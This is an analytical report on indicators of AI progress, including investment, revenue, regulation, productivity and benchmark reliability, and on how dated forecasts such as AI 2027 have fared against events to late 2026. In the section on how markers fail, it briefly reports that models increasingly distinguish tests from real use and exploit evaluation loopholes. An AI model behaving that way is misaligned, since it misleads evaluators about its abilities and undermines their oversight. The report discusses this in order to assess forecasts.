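Investors have become more doubtful about AI. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

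Tight financing slows AI capability and deployment only after a delay, because companies keep installing chips they have already paid for. Share prices are therefore an early but ambiguous sign of this obstacle, while cancelled chip orders would be a later and more specific one. The fall in share prices weakens the high rating that Sarma and colleagues give to capital investment, since a signal that can reverse within weeks is not very robust. The level of spending would be a better measure.

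Growing revenue makes AI companies less dependent on investors. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 that he covers, it was growing eightfold a year. Revenue is a marker of deployment because it shows what customers are willing to pay for.

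Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The apparent acceleration in the figures may therefore reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total. Suppose one company starts with 80% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 20% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. A planner who saw only the total would mistake the change in market share for an accelerant.

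### Law

Most current law is an obstacle to deployment. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose models' access to the EU market and fine their providers. However, the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay makes these systems easier to deploy now, but a planner should expect the obstacle to return.

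A law that limited training would be an obstacle to capability, but none of the current American proposals has become law. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. In November, several nonprofits asked a California court to block further development of the most advanced models. Six companies made commitments to the White House that include internal safety teams and outside auditors, but these are voluntary and don't limit what the companies may build.

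These events are hard to turn into a trend, because one law or court order could matter more than dozens of failed attempts. A planner could separately estimate how likely a binding limit on training is and how much delay it would cause, as in the care-robot example, and update both estimates when a bill passes a committee or a judge grants a temporary order. A bill's introduction is weak evidence that a limit is coming, since legislators introduce many bills that never pass.

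### Adoption and productivity

AI has spread quickly but unevenly. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. These figures show how many people use AI but not how much they rely on it, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as someone who has reorganised a business around it.

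Economic effects are smaller so far. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. This increase comes from spending on AI and share prices, not from AI doing useful work, so it is not evidence of transformation.

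Planners can learn little more from the labour market. *Fortune* reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country with an unemployment rate of 4.0%. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Slow adoption is an obstacle to AI's economic effects rather than to its capabilities, and productivity data would be slow to show a change. If AI made a tenth of workers 10% more productive, total output per hour would rise by about 1%. Spread over three years, that is a third of a percentage point a year, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. Firms' productivity may also dip before it rises. Sarma and colleagues describe the "productivity J-curve" hypothesis, which holds that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after a long period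 of investment in new skills and ways of working. We would expect weak productivity figures today whether AI will transform the economy in ten years or never, so they are mainly evidence against a transformation that is already under way.

### How these markers fail

A test stops being informative when models pass almost all of it. In 2020 GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test could barely separate them. A METR progress report (2026) describes the same problem with its original estimate of how long a task models can complete, because most of the tasks it used took people eight hours or less. If a model fails only a few tasks, one lucky success can change its estimate a lot. A planner who sees scores level off should check whether the models have stopped improving or the test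 has become too easy to measure further improvement.

Models may also have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which researchers hid one answer option in MMLU questions, and GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing option 57% of the time. Developers can inflate scores in other ways. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking, and the version it released was substantially different. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. That access makes the scores harder to trust, though it does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems.

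New mathematical results avoid this problem, but experts may still have to work out how much of a proof came from earlier research. When OpenAI released an AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, a committee of outside experts accepted the proof but said it did not properly credit the human work it relied on.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole can make a model look more capable than it is, while behaving differently in a test can hide a dangerous ability. Because scores can be too high or too low, a planner can't correct them by lowering them all.

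Public measurements also miss models that companies have not released. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems, according to the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams. METR's figure of 27 hours covers only public models. If a company's internal model were six months ahead and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, its horizon would be about 86 hours. Outsiders would see each threshold passed six months late, or later if the company delayed release further.

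Finally, many of these markers share causes. A single improvement in models can lead to longer horizons, higher test scores, rising revenue and more AI-written code. Some markers are also mathematically related. Naam's horizons, for example, come from a capability index, so they can't independently confirm it. Obstacles share causes too. A loss of investor confidence could slow chip orders, power projects and hiring in the same year. The planner should group markers by cause before counting how many support a scenario.

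### The markers side by side

The table uses the three paths described by Bengio and colleagues for capability, and separate labels for deployment and economic effects.

| Marker | Latest value | Scenario favoured | What would reverse the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | Up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months | Acceleration on checkable work | Doubling times of seven months or more on tasks that are still hard |
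| Research tasks inside OpenAI | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks completed without help | Continued progress, with people still needed | Success above 80% on similar tasks within a year |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate (1.3 to 3 times) | Acceleration | Evidence that computing power or the choice of index explains the rise |
| Research judgement | METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful | Continued progress | Evaluators routinely adopting AI designs |
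| Mathematics | Proofs of major open problems | Acceleration on checkable work | A year with few important new results |
| AI chip sales | Computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023 | Slower growth in training and deployment | Growth returning to fourfold or more |
| Power | Largest data centre at 946 megawatts | No clear direction from one reading | A run of completed or cancelled larger sites would give one |
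| Financing | Chip shares down a quarter in two months | Slower building after a delay | Chip orders rising despite lower share prices |
| Law | EU duties postponed, no American limit on training | Little delay for now | A binding limit on training, or a court order |
| Productivity | American output per hour up 2.1% in a year | Slow economic effects | Several quarters well above the recent range, led by industries that use AI heavily |

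## How dated AI scenarios compare with events

Most AI markers have no deadline, so it is hard to say when one has counted against a scenario. But a few published scenarios date their milestones, and some of those dates have passed.

The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The table shows the main steps and how much faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than people could without AI.

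| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Speed of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear but are unreliable | Not given |
| Early 2026 | AI automates much of the company's coding | 1.5 times |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others | 1.9 times |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 times |
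| June 2027 | Most of the company's staff can no longer contribute | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | 2,000 times |

AI 2027's later dates depend almost entirely on one accelerant, AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that people without AI would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. If AI makes research 25 times faster at the start of that step and 250 times faster by the end, the 19 years shrink to about three months. At the speed forecast for March 2027, the same work would still take nearly five years. The 19-year estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. Even with the full acceleration, 380 years of work would take about five years.

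The March 2027 date comes mainly from a trend in task horizons, measured at an 80% success rate. The forecast starts with a horizon of 30 minutes and requires a horizon of a little over a working year, which is about 12 doublings. At four months each, the 12th would come in spring 2029. But Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that each doubling is 15% easier than the one before. If each therefore takes 15% less time, the 12th comes after 23 months, in March 2027. On the same assumption, the horizon would become infinite after 27 months.

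The scenario allows for some obstacles. When algorithmic research runs ten times faster, overall progress runs only about five times faster, because roughly half of past progress came from more computing power. But limited computing power never stops the acceleration. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. Regulation has little effect because OpenBrain has the President's support. Slow adoption also matters little, because the milestones all happen inside a single company.

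### How the authors scored it

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. They reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

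Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% figure by averaging categories. Averaging individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which is weaker evidence of what AI can do.

They then used the pace to revise the dates. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. They moved this to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

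The same data can also show events on schedule or about a third slower than predicted, depending on which forecast they are compared with. METR's horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on a graph they had shared, which contained an error.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The increase came partly from removing some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores and therefore the SWE-bench miss. Removing them makes sense for estimating the current pace, but judging how accurate the scenario was requires including them.

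### How the dates moved

In early 2026, newspapers reported that the AI 2027 authors had moved their date from 2027 to around 2030. Their forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines suggested. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the reports compared an old most likely year with new medians. A forecast with a small chance of very late dates has a median later than its most likely year. When AI 2027 was published, the authors' medians for a superhuman coder already ranged from 2028 to 2030, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

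The table lists the main revisions. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date | Revised forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder somewhat later in Lifland's model | Criticism of the model |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI moves from 2028 to the end of 2029 | No very large jump in capability during 2025 |
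| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in the old model | Lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before then |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in task horizons, and demand for coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, and revenue |
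| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Kokotajlo made the August 2025 change after talking to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt says he had thought larger training runs might produce eight-hour task horizons by then. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no such jump. The December change concerned the scenario's main accelerant, AI's help with research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of that help in its early stages.

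Part of the April 2026 change came from a new threshold instead of new measurements. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August the group preferred a different marker, the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. His full model lets the doublings speed up, which is one reason his median was earlier. But a METR study had measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to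 1.2, although METR thought these were too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029.

### The November revision

Twelve weeks later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

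The wide range around METR's estimate could reverse this result. In the scenario, algorithmic research runs 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, which makes overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. If the pace at Anthropic has risen only to 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the rise, then AI alone has made progress 1.24 times as fast. Events would then be more than half a year behind the scenario. METR is guessing at the 80%, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), and thinks other factors probably helped when the acceleration began in late 2025.

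The result also exposed a weakness in the group's model, since even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. In the few simulated runs that match the result, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Those runs may match for the wrong reasons, so the simpler extrapolations, which range from about July 2027 to mid-2028, seem a better guide. However, several of these extrapolations rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

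Automating AI research also need not lead to the intelligence explosion that follows in *AI 2027*. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the process into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's report greatly raised his estimate of the first link but changed his view of the second much less, because computing power could still become a bottleneck later. He therefore considers early automation of AI research much more likely than he did before, but an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely.

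### AI as Normal Technology

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (not the Kapoor of the chipmaking study) set out a very different view. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they don't deny that AI could transform society, but they expect the transformation to take decades. They also reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

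Their reason is that inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are different processes. Better AI most directly speeds up invention. Organisations still have to discover where a product fails, redesign jobs around it and change their rules, and they must move carefully where mistakes can kill people.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), on the day of the AI Futures Project's November revision. They accept that advanced AI could be transformative, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.

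In a separate note, Narayanan applies this to AI research, using programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people can specify as a task, while people keep the essential work between tasks that is hard to specify. A second obstacle is that researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas, so each could produce more while the field advances more slowly.

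Several developments could count against this view. Hospitals or courts might hand high-stakes work to AI within a year or two of it becoming capable of doing it. Output might jump when AI takes over the last tasks in a job, or AI might improve itself without people slowing the process. The original essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

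Progress in AI capabilities alone is weak evidence either way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that readers who moved towards the normal-technology view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The warning is consistent with that view, but it means that most of the available measurements can't test the view's main claim.

### Two readings of one chart

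Both groups have discussed an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research work AI has automated, and to what level. Lifland and colleagues extend the chart's lines and arrive at a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan points out that the highest level, apparently full autonomy on a task, is still at 0%, and he expects no sudden change even if every line approaches 100%.

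Narayanan and Lifland could both be right, because of how Lifland and colleagues define the milestone. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Suppose people alone would produce 10 useful results a year, AI alone 12, and the two together 40. The company has reached the milestone, but it would lose 70% of its results without its people, so Narayanan's human bottleneck would remain. To judge between the two views, a planner would need to know how much research would slow without people. In *AI 2027*, losing them in June 2027 would slow research by half.

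The groups agree that a closed loop of self-improvement is the most dangerous step. Narayanan thinks that the human bottleneck helps people stay in control, and that the loop is a better target for regulation than computing power. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down before they reach the loop, ideally under an international agreement. The groups disagree mainly about how close the loop is and how much it would change.

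### The OECD's scenarios to 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes three paths to 2030 based on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD has four scenarios because it treats a stall and a slowdown separately. Which one happens depends mainly on whether developers can get around bottlenecks and how much AI speeds up AI research.

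These scenarios have no monthly milestones, so they can't be wrong about details, but they are harder to score before 2030. Progress during 2026 rules out a stall that had begun by the start of that year, but not one that begins in 2027. *AI 2027* belongs in the accelerating group, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with all four scenarios, since AI could improve quickly while organisations adopt it slowly.

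### Claims already due

The table covers claims whose date or condition arrived by early December 2026. None of the OECD's scenarios is due.

| Claim | What happened | Does it separate the scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents appear but struggle to gain wide use (*AI 2027*, mid-2025) | Correct | No, it fits them all |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified (*AI 2027*, mid-2025) | 74.5% | Somewhat: it counts against *AI 2027*'s pace |
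| $18 billion in annualised revenue at the leading company (*AI 2027*, late 2025) | About $20 billion | Little: revenue can grow fast from a small base even if diffusion is slow |
| Leading company three to nine months ahead of rivals (*AI 2027*, late 2025) | Zero to two months | No, it is wrong about competition more than timing |
| Algorithmic research 50% faster with AI (*AI 2027*, early 2026) | Reached by October on METR's central estimate, perhaps late | Yes, it favours acceleration if METR is right |
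| China brings its AI companies together in a state-led effort (*AI 2027*, mid-2026) | No sign of it | No, for the same reason as the lead over rivals |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind (*AI 2027*, mid-2026) | About four months | No |
| No sudden change when AI writes nearly all the code (Narayanan) | Correct so far | No, OpenBrain also keeps its engineers |
| Economic transformation is slow (*AI as Normal Technology*) | Productivity growth is still ordinary | No, *AI 2027* also has only limited effects by late 2026 |

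Most of the results fit every scenario. Ordinary productivity figures, for instance, fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and *AI 2027*, which puts the large changes in 2027. Some claims can't be scored until the end of December, including a 30% rise in share prices over 2026 and coding horizons of about three working weeks at 80% success.

*AI 2027* already seems to have overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete on its own, though. Naam calculates that the scenario's task horizons are 111 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 114 times as long as those at Google. If he and METR are both roughly right, AI is speeding up research as the scenario predicts, but without doing the long independent tasks that were supposed to make this possible. In that case, a planner should revise the scenario's causal chain as well as its date.

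Other scenarios have had similarly mixed results. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's major predictions, it rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. It also states what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the grades easier to challenge.

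### Right milestones with the wrong dates

A scenario can predict events in the right order and still get their dates wrong by years, because order and pace depend on different assumptions. For example, everything in *AI 2027* up to the superhuman coder could happen in the predicted order but at 65% of the predicted speed.

Stretching a scenario's timeline is a reasonable first correction, but it assumes that every later step will be late by the same proportion. Using this method in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress from full coding automation to superintelligence to occur between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November they thought much of that progress might happen in 2027, because the accelerant had apparently become stronger. A planner should therefore estimate separately how late the early trends are and how strong the accelerant is.

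If a scenario's timeline can be stretched by any amount, the scenario can never be proved wrong. A milestone that arrives in 2040 would only mean that events had run at 15% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered it plausible that the 2027 part of their story could run up to five times slower or faster, so a year of events might take from ten weeks to five years. They were honest about their uncertainty, but such a wide range leaves few outcomes before the 2030s that would prove them wrong.

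### Honest updating or avoiding refutation

Kokotajlo moved his dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, and the group published its reasons each time. Someone who only wanted to protect a failed prediction would have had little reason to move its date earlier again. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) reports that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. His median had moved to 2028 by publication, but the group kept the scenario's dates.

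The three revisions of 2026 all went in the same direction. This is only a weak sign that the group reacts too slowly to evidence, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

Changes in what the group is forecasting are more of a concern. Its main milestone has changed from a superhuman coder to an automated coder and then to a superhuman AI researcher, so a reader who compared the dates as if they were for the same milestone would misjudge how far the group's views had moved. Since August 2026, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slowed AI down, the forecasts would be untested rather than wrong. A planner has to add the chance of a slowdown to get an overall forecast. For example, if the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is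 a 20% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is 48%.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not had to make similar revisions, but their main claim covers decades and has no intermediate dates to check it against. They could make it easier to test by predicting, for instance, what share of hospitals will by 2030 let AI make some treatment decisions without a doctor's approval, and saying what figure would change their minds.
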